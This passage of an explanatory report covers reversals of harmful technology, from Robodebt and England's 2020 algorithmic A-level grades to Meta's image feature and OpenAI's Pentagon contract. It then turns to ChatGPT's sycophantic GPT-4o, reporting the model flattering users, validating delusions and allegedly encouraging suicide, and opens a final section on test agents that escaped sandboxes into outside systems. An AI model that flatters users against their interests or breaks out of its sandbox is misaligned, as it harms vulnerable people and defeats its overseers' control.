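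The Royal Commission recommended that proposals sent to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law must change. It also wanted departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

### Accountability up to December 2026

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024, that body declined to investigate them. It expected little new evidence and saw no public value in repeating the inquiry, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. It began an investigation in April 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest.

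In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak. De Somerville called the outcome "grossly disappointing". Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the referrals to the federal police and other bodies are also complete, which makes a prosecution look unlikely.

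Disciplinary proceedings went somewhat further. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that Renée Leon, who headed Human Services from 2017 and had since left the public service, had broken public-service rules 13 times. Among other things, she had delayed telling her minister that averaging was unlawful.

The Royal Commission's documents, many of which had not been disclosed in the original class action, also supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. Such a claim alleges that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and to the harm. Two recipients sought to overturn the 2021 settlement on that basis. In 2025 the government agreed to the larger settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026.

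Parliament has dealt with the unpublished rulings more directly. The tribunal's replacement, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant points of law. It can require a department to attend, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue rulings that most other members must consider. The reform also revived an advisory council on administrative law, which the government had stopped funding in the same budget in which it adopted Robodebt.

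Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. But he concedes that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by offering to settle, much as Human Services did with Masterton.

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Royal Commission asked the government to consider one. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting in January 2025 but has given no date for a draft. Independent member of parliament Kate Chaney's bill was still before the lower house in November 2026, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

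That month the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It gave the example of a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct its results.

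## Three reversals within days: exam grades, an image feature and a military contract

The Australian government gave up income averaging five years after its own lawyers had questioned it. Three other organisations changed course within days of a public outcry. In August 2020 the British government withdrew exam grades set by an algorithm in England, four days after students received them. In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, amended a contract with the US military after three days. In July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, removed an image feature three days after launching it.

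### How Ofqual turned rankings into grades

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Universities choose students largely by their A-levels, the exams taken at 18, so students still needed grades. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject and to rank the students.

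The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1 percent to 65 percent. Some schools had also been more generous than others. Ofqual put more trust in teachers' rankings of their students, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. So it kept each school's ranking and used the school's past results to decide how many students would get each grade.

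For each grade, Ofqual predicted the share of a class that would get that grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's earlier students who reached the grade. The variable *q* is the share of this year's class that would reach it if they progressed like students nationally with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and *p* is the same figure for the school's earlier classes. The variable *r* is the proportion of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find, and the adjustment shrinks as *r* falls.

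Ofqual gives the example of a class of 35 at a school where 42.7 percent of earlier students got at least a B. This year's class has slightly better GCSEs, so the prediction rises:

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) ≈ 47.5 percent

That is 16.6 students, so the 17 ranked highest get a B or better. The same method gives an A* to the top three and a U (a fail) to the student in last place, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass. Exam boards then changed the grades of some students near the boundaries to fit national predictions. If nobody at a school had recently got an A* and this year's class looked no stronger, even an outstanding student would normally not get one.

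Past results don't reliably predict a small class's grades, because one or two unusual students can change the percentages. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, based on both current and past entries, Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades, which were generous. Private schools have more small classes, so their students benefited more. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, admitted this but argued that private schools would have gained even more if Ofqual had used only teachers' grades.

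Just under 40 percent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' assessments, according to a figure the MP Ian Mearns put to Williamson. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 percent matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. Both figures can be right, because most reductions were by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. Based on Ofqual's entry figures, there were about 800,000 A-level grades, so roughly 300,000 were lower than the teacher's.

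### What Ofqual and ministers knew

Ofqual had wanted to hold exams with students sitting apart or, failing that, delay them. On 16 March it warned ministers in writing that adjusting teachers' grades fairly for every student would be "challenging, if not impossible", according to its executive director Julie Swan in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). A paper for ministers on 1 May described the risk of widespread dissatisfaction. On 7 August Ofqual warned the prime minister's office of the risk to unusually strong students and to schools that had expected better results.

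Over the summer Ofqual also compared the model's grades with the teachers' and looked for anomalies, such as high achievers at schools with weak past results. It found that about 0.2 percent of results looked suspect, which would be some 1,600 A-level grades. Its lawyers advised that extra rules to fix them would be arbitrary, so Ofqual left the suspect grades to appeals.

That count left out most of the students who would feel wronged. Taylor later asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 would do worse in the exam and get a B. Without exams, Ofqual had to pick the 200 by statistics and rank. None of those 200 grades would look anomalous, yet each student could reasonably think they deserved an A.

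Ofqual took some comfort from tests on 2019 data, in which the model predicted more than 90 percent of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But these tests assumed that teachers would rank students correctly, and they counted a B as accurate for a student who had earned an A.

The Education Committee asked Ofqual in early July to publish the model. Ofqual held back the exact formula until results day so that nobody could work out the grades early. The schools minister, Nick Gibb, met Ofqual every week but did not ask to see the algorithm. He explained in ITV News' *Ministers warned about risk of model to disadvantaged A-level pupils weeks ago* (2020) that implementing the model was the independent regulator's job. Camden reports in the trade paper FE Week that Williamson insisted he had learned of problems only a couple of days after students got their results. Ministers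 had known about the risks for months, though Williamson may not have seen how individual schools had fared until then.

Scotland abandoned its adjusted grades in the week before England's results, which gave English officials a last warning. Critics in Scotland had objected that the system marked down students from poor areas most heavily, so English officials checked their own system for the same problem. The share of poorer students in England with a grade C or above was 10.42 percentage points lower than under their teachers' grades, compared with 8.34 points lower for richer students. Ofqual was satisfied because the gaps between groups in the final results were close to those of earlier years. But Scotland had given more weight to teachers' grades than England did, and the public had still rejected the results. Checking for bias between groups could not reassure students who objected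 to a formula deciding their grades.

### The weekend of the reversal

Williamson responded to Scotland on 12 August by promising that students could appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual thought this risky because few students had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. Results came out on 13 August, and student protests followed, according to The Independent's *'Worst-case scenario': Government pushed forward with flawed A-level algorithm despite other options*.

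On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for the new appeals. Williamson's department had approved the rules, but that evening he phoned to ask for more generous ones, and Ofqual took the published rules down. Taylor told MPs that Williamson had asked for the change, while Williamson denied asking Ofqual to remove the published rules.

Ofqual's board now expected appeals based on mock exam results to give 85 to 90 percent of candidates their teachers' grades. The rest would miss out because they had no suitable mock result, and the delay from appeals would put university places at risk. On Sunday the board decided to use teachers' grades for everyone, and the government announced the change on Monday. Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

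Williamson told the Education Committee that too many students had the wrong grade for any appeals system to handle. That was probably true, but the number of wrong grades had not changed since Thursday. Scotland's reversal had already pushed him into promising wider appeals, and the protests made it hard to offer anything less generous.

The government reversed itself four days after results day, but about two months after Ofqual began examining the anomalies. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, concluded that Ofqual "chose to carry on" despite serious doubts, according to The Independent's *Ofqual 'chose to carry on' despite concerns over exam results algorithm*. Taylor defended this decision by arguing that a regulator should not block an elected minister's policy merely because it expects the public to dislike it. But the law required Ofqual to award grades that commanded public confidence,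 and Ofqual could refuse a direction that contradicted this duty.

### What the teachers' grades cost

Because students kept whichever grade was higher, at least 13.9 percent of A-level grades were A*s, nearly double the share in 2019. Ofqual had a legal duty to keep standards consistent from year to year, and the reversal gave up that consistency to recover public confidence.

Many students who had missed their university offers on Thursday now met them. The MP Christian Wakeford expected that, because more students were starting that year, those who had to sit exams in the autumn would probably wait another year for a place. Taylor acknowledged the disruption to universities and to the following year's candidates. Robert Halfon complained that 450,000 students taking BTECs, which are vocational qualifications, had suffered because their results were delayed. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned.

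The remedy created new grievances. Some schools had kept their estimates close to past results, while others had been generous, and disagreeing with a teacher's judgement was not grounds for appeal. The MP David Simmonds received more complaints about the reversal than about the original grades. Taylor maintained that, relative to other students, strong candidates from poor areas had done better under the calculated grades than under the teachers' grades. The protests helped students who could see that the model had marked them down, but did little for those with strict teachers or those who would compete for places a year later.

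### Meta's image feature

Meta launched Muse Image, an AI image generator, on 7 July 2026. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a new picture. Meta did not notify the person, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta had switched the feature on for every public account, so anyone who objected had to opt out. A machine-written summary, OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), adds that opting out did not remove pictures already made.

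Instagram users were outraged by Meta's AI image feature, according to Fortune (2026). Social Media Today reported that talent agencies advised clients to opt out. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that a Hollywood union also criticised the feature. Meta withdrew it on 10 July, about 77 hours after announcing it.

According to Meta's updated announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company removed only the option to tag public accounts as source material. It kept Muse Image itself, along with more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories and image generation in WhatsApp, and still planned to bring it to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. Users can still blend several photos, so someone who saves a stranger's picture can presumably upload it by hand. The announcement does not mention the images people had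 already made.

The National argues that Meta should have expected the anger, because polls had shown growing unease about AI for more than a year. That seems right, but the polls only show what Meta could have known. It is not public whether anyone inside the company objected before the launch.

### OpenAI's military contract

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hours later, on 27 February, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. OpenAI had previously won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), but the new agreement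 covered classified systems.

OpenAI published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This left a gap because some surveillance is lawful. For example, an agency might buy people's location records from a commercial seller and have a model search them.

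On 2 March OpenAI announced two more clauses. One bars intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the other specifies that this includes tracking them with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service, but the two clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise. As of 3 March the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

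The rest of the published terms stayed the same. The Pentagon could still use the models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards. The ban on the models independently directing autonomous weapons still applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to current law and policy even if these later change.

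The new surveillance clauses cover "intentional" and "deliberate" acts, so the Pentagon might argue that they do not apply to information about Americans collected incidentally. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations only raised more doubts about how far the company would go along with the government.

Staff publicly questioned the deal and some users cancelled their accounts, according to The Decoder. Geo News' *OpenAI backtracks on Pentagon deal after user revolt, admits move was 'sloppy'* also counts an open letter from about 100 OpenAI and 796 Google employees as part of the backlash. But the signatories urged both companies to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, which suggests that they wrote the letter before OpenAI agreed to the deal.

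### The 295 percent rise in app removals

Geo News described a "mass exodus of users" and reported, without naming its source, that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app had risen by 295 percent. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that sells estimates of app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, compared uninstalls in the United States on Saturday 28 February with those on the day before. There were nearly four times as many on Saturday, but Lee gives no absolute number, so we can't tell how many people left.

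Her other figures suggest a real protest but no mass departure of users. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily removals were about three times as high as in the previous 30 days. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell by 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but was only 2 percent below the previous week's level. Worldwide use rose by 3 percent on Monday. Anthropic's app, Claude, reached the top of Apple's American download chart, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

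OpenAI therefore acted before it had lost many users. It may have feared losing more, or worried about its staff, but the public figures are not enough to tell these motives apart.

### Why the changes were quick

Unlike people who received Robodebt notices, students in England all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their university offers and their teachers' expectations.

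Meta's feature exposed far more people, but most could not tell whether anyone had used their photos. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a woman who did not know that someone was using her face until another person told her. Users could see, however, that Meta had switched on a setting in their accounts, and this gave them a shared complaint.

The OpenAI protest was about the contract's wording, since nobody had shown that the Pentagon had used the models to spy on Americans. Any such use later would be classified. TechRadar reported that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that secrecy would make the effects of military AI hard to understand. The public could object to the contract in March because OpenAI had published parts of it, but may never learn whether the Pentagon keeps to the new terms.

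All three organisations also had a substitute available. The government could not bring back the exams, but exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June. Meta only had to remove one way of choosing a picture, much as OpenAI could return to an earlier model in 2025 when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI needed the Pentagon's consent to change its contract, but the Pentagon had already told the company that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that was true, the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to the new clauses.

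The reversals did little damage to Meta, which lost one feature, or to OpenAI, which kept its contract. England's reversal created a heavy burden, but much of it fell on universities and later applicants. Keeping the calculated grades had also become difficult by that weekend, because the government would have had to run a huge appeals process before the university term began.

### Recognising harm or losing support

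Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept calculated grades. He denied that the algorithm was unfit for its purpose. These statements alone express regret about lost support, but he also conceded that the grades were too inaccurate for individuals and that people had "quite reasonably" refused them. He concluded that candidates need some test through which they can affect their own results, and that a regulator that cannot reproduce exam grades should not pretend to. He said the real aim had been to get students to their next stage of education. Taylor was questioning the goal of imitating exam grades, which is close to what Argyris called double-loop learning. Williamson still defended the idea of calculated grades but accepted that the results "were not fair".

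OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Geo News left out "looked", which made him seem to admit that the deal was opportunistic and sloppy, not only that it appeared so. The company presented the new clauses as a clearer statement of principles it already held, but one of its researchers, Noam Brown, acknowledged a gap in the contract itself. TechRadar quotes him as saying that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways in which AI could enable legal surveillance. He also thought people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

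Meta gave the least sign of recognising a harm. It said it had meant "to give people control" and that, according to feedback, the feature had "missed the mark". But the feature gave people control only if they knew about it and turned it off. Meta did not admit that it should have asked them first, or promise to ask before switching on another such feature.

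## ChatGPT's flattering model, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users noticeably more. The company withdrew the update within days, about as quickly as Meta later dropped its image feature. But earlier versions of GPT-4o had flattered people too, and OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. Many users liked the model as it was and protested when OpenAI removed it, whereas England's students and Instagram's users had wanted the practices they complained about to stop.

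### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Besides complimenting users, a sycophantic model can endorse a bad plan or leave out the other side of a quarrel.

Sycophancy can arise from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this method the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

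Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job to start a business that has no customers. On the main signal, which measures accuracy and usefulness, a candid answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. On users' approval, the candid answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

candid = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

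The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. At *w* = 0.25, it scores 0.725 and the flattering answer scores 0.675. Suppose engineers then make two other changes that each add 0.03 to the flattering answer's score. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so engineers who test them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Both together raise the flattering answer's score to 0.735, which puts it ahead.

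A model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that recent research mostly treats sycophancy as a by-product of training on human feedback, without assuming any motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic answers as ones that exploit quirks in the people who rate them without being better answers.

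### The update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the incident twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the company returned to an earlier version of the model, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, is more useful because it describes the decision to launch.

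Engineers had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, users' stored memories and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a new reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes the changes one by one.

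Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's maths, coding, chat and personality, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff had long conversations with the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off and others were more worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

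No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Company researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh figures that favoured the update against unease that nobody could quantify. It released the update and later admitted that this "was the wrong call". Ofqual had also relied on reassuring tests in 2020.

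The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company said the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. To limit the damage, engineers late that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

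The reversal started four days after first use. The first evidence inside the company was the testers' unease before the launch, so the delay was somewhat longer than four days. OpenAI does not say when the testers made their remarks.

### What OpenAI added to its release process

OpenAI promised to test every update for sycophancy before release. It also promised to treat hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B test results looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

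The promise about testers' impressions is the most important of these, because it addresses the decision OpenAI got wrong. A sycophancy test would catch a repeat of the April problem, but the next fault may be something nobody has thought to measure. This promise is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they cannot see what the testers report or whether anyone acts on it.

OpenAI partly questioned the measure it had been using, which is what Argyris meant by double-loop learning. But in its first account it also promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which can still reward flattery. If a chatbot wrongly convinces someone that a friend was to blame for a quarrel, that person may stay satisfied with the advice for years.

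### What users' ratings leave out

Experiments at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon help explain why OpenAI's figures had looked good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers also tested a large set of harmful or irresponsible actions, and 47 percent of the answers that took a clear position endorsed the action.

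The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports that models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. The figure is probably a difference in percentage points, not a ratio, because it seems to be the average of the gaps on three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). The version of GPT-4o tested was from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

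The researchers then tested how flattering answers affect people. In the first experiment, 804 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer. Each participant read an AI reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it. The journal version added a second experiment, which repeated this with 801 people and told some of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove.

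| Experiment | Belief in being right, on a 7-point scale | Willingness to make amends, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

After reading either approving or critical answers, participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approval. One possible reason is that the approving answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

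Yet participants rated the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. After the live chats, they trusted the approving model more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair.

OpenAI's A/B test compared users' ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model would probably have done better on all of them. Usage figures would not show the harm if, for instance, a user never apologized to her sister. Casualty reports in Afghanistan could make strikes that nobody had examined look harmless, but OpenAI's dashboards had a worse fault because they could count harmful answers as successes.

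The experiments lacked a neutral comparison, which is an important limitation. Cheng and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so some of the preference for the first may be a dislike of being scolded. The researchers report that people often took neutral answers as approval, which is a fair reason for leaving them out, but without them nobody can tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The disputes in the live chats were also real and ambiguous, so some participants who became more convinced that they were right may have been right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what they did.

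### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the comparison that those experiments lacked. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing, sharing money, forecasting and judging public policies. Participants first indicated which way they leaned. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary AI chatbot, some discussed it with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest did not discuss it.

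The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user already favoured. But people who had talked to it ended up less extreme than people who had no chat. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a right answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. The more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, but it did not leave people more extreme than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the opposite of the main result.

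This is probably because a flattering adviser can still tell people things they had not considered. The result is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does not ruin advice in general. It is weaker evidence about the cases that worried OpenAI's critics, because deciding how to invest money is not much like deciding whether one's mother is a spy.

Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with the other experiments, in which people preferred approval, if users like moderate flattery but dislike more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, a company that flatters users too much, as OpenAI did in April 2025, suffers commercially, but companies have little commercial reason to go below the usual level. OpenAI's A/B test may have failed to detect even the excessive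 flattery because it compared whole versions of the model, and users could have put up with the praise because they liked the more up-to-date information.

### Lawsuits over users in crisis

The most serious claims concern people who were already vulnerable. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

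Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. If his parents are right, the fault was already present in the earlier GPT-4o, and rolling back the update could not have removed it. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* also argues that the April update made an existing pattern much worse, citing a Rolling Stone article on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced.

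Others have made comparable claims. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed the estate's case to continue in April 2026. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths, because OpenAI had objected only that a similar lawsuit was under way in a state court. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

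In October 2026 eight American states also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's own accounts partly support this, since they show that the company rewarded answers users approved of and launched the April update because users liked it. They do not show that it wanted dependent users, and OpenAI presents the flattery as a mistake that broke its written rules. If the cases reach trial, internal documents might settle what the company intended.

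People who repeat an allegation can also end up presenting it as fact. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 for such behaviour was "woefully inadequate", but its source is the Raines' court filing.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Sam Altman said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the percentages come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

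These numbers do not measure how much distress ChatGPT causes, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill or suicidal. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and count. But with so many users, even a small change in the model's behaviour matters. If a more flattering version made things worse for one in every hundred people with signs of suicidal planning, it would harm 12,000 people a week.

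### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who regarded the older model as a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI later said that these users had needed time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Some of the people exposed to GPT-4o defended it, unlike those exposed to the other practices in this history, such as air strikes in Afghanistan and Robodebt. A company that withdraws a model its customers like can reasonably be accused of deciding what is good for them. Losing a familiar chatbot overnight may itself be painful for a lonely person, and many subscribers presumably used GPT-4o for harmless tasks such as drafting stories.

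The case for overriding users depends on whether they knew what they were getting. Someone who asks for encouragement and receives it has no complaint. But participants in the Stanford experiments called the approving model objective, which suggests that they mistook flattery for an independent opinion. Those who saw it as more objective were also more strongly affected. Labelling replies as machine-written would not solve this, because participants who believed a machine had written the reply trusted it less, but it changed their judgement just as much.

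Flattery also affects people who have no say in which model the user prefers, such as the friend who does not get an apology and, if the claims about her death are true, Soelberg's mother.

A company could try to keep the warmth and remove the bad advice. In the first Stanford experiment, the model's approval changed how people judged the dispute and whether they meant to make amends, but a warm, informal style did not. So in principle users could have a friendly model that tells them when they are wrong. Training such a model may be harder, because research cited by Ye and colleagues found that models trained to be warm also become substantially more sycophantic. But other studies in the same review found that engineers can adjust a model's praise and its agreement separately, which gives some hope.

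In its first account, OpenAI had proposed letting users choose among several default personalities. That accommodates people who want a gentler manner, but if one of the personalities is flattering, the people most at risk may be the ones who pick it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. It gave low use as the reason. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, though that could have been several hundred thousand people. The retirement resembles the end of crop spraying in Vietnam in that the organisation stopped without agreeing that the practice itself had been harmful. OpenAI had recognised the harm of the April update but never said the same of GPT-4o as a whole.

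The company handled a planned sexually explicit mode differently. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI postponed the feature, then shelved it in March 2026. Some adults had presumably looked forward to it, but nobody had grown attached to it, so shelving it took nothing away from users. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost was still low. With GPT-4o, part of that cost was users' attachment, which had been growing since the model's release in May 2024.

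### Whether newer models flatter less

OpenAI reported that it had made GPT-5 less sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in ChatGPT itself, whereas most researchers test models through the programming interface (API). Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies over 20 turns. Harmful behaviour, such as flattery, escalation and support for delusions, was about three times as common in GPT-4o's replies as in GPT-5's. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

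The sample was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), but the main results held with either grader's scores. The researchers' finding about the API, the connection programmers use, is more troubling for other studies. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, and the results reversed when the researchers tested the API again two months later. A company can evidently change how a model behaves without renaming it, so a favourable test may soon be out of date.

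The industry as a whole has not clearly improved. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models, whose average sycophancy scores were 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The middle generation was slightly more sycophantic than the first, and the latest was about as sycophantic as the first.

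Anthropic's audit is more encouraging, though the company was assessing its own products. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that the audit rated Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, at 1.60 and Opus 5 at 1.77 on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. Each figure averages about 4,000 automated conversations. These scores are not comparable with the Gemini scores, which come from a different test.

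Researchers do not agree on what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues describe one test that ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another that ranked it as the least. The first measured whether a model would give up a correct answer after a user disputed it, and the second measured how far it validated people who asked for personal advice. GPT-5 still did badly on the second test, despite OpenAI's reported improvements. Of the papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 examined whether models give in on matters of fact, while only 12 examined praise of the user. A company could therefore require its models to pass the most common kind of test and still release one that tells people they were right to cut off a friend.

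An average can hide the same problem. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

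## AI agents that entered outside systems, and the training pauses of 2026

AI companies test and train their most capable models by having them carry out tasks as agents, which take actions with software tools, often over many steps. Developers run thousands of agents at once in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them out of other people's systems. In 2026 some of these sandboxes failed, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Both companies then paused part of their testing and training. OpenAI resumed, then paused again in September after another agent reached the internet.

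### Why the safeguards were off

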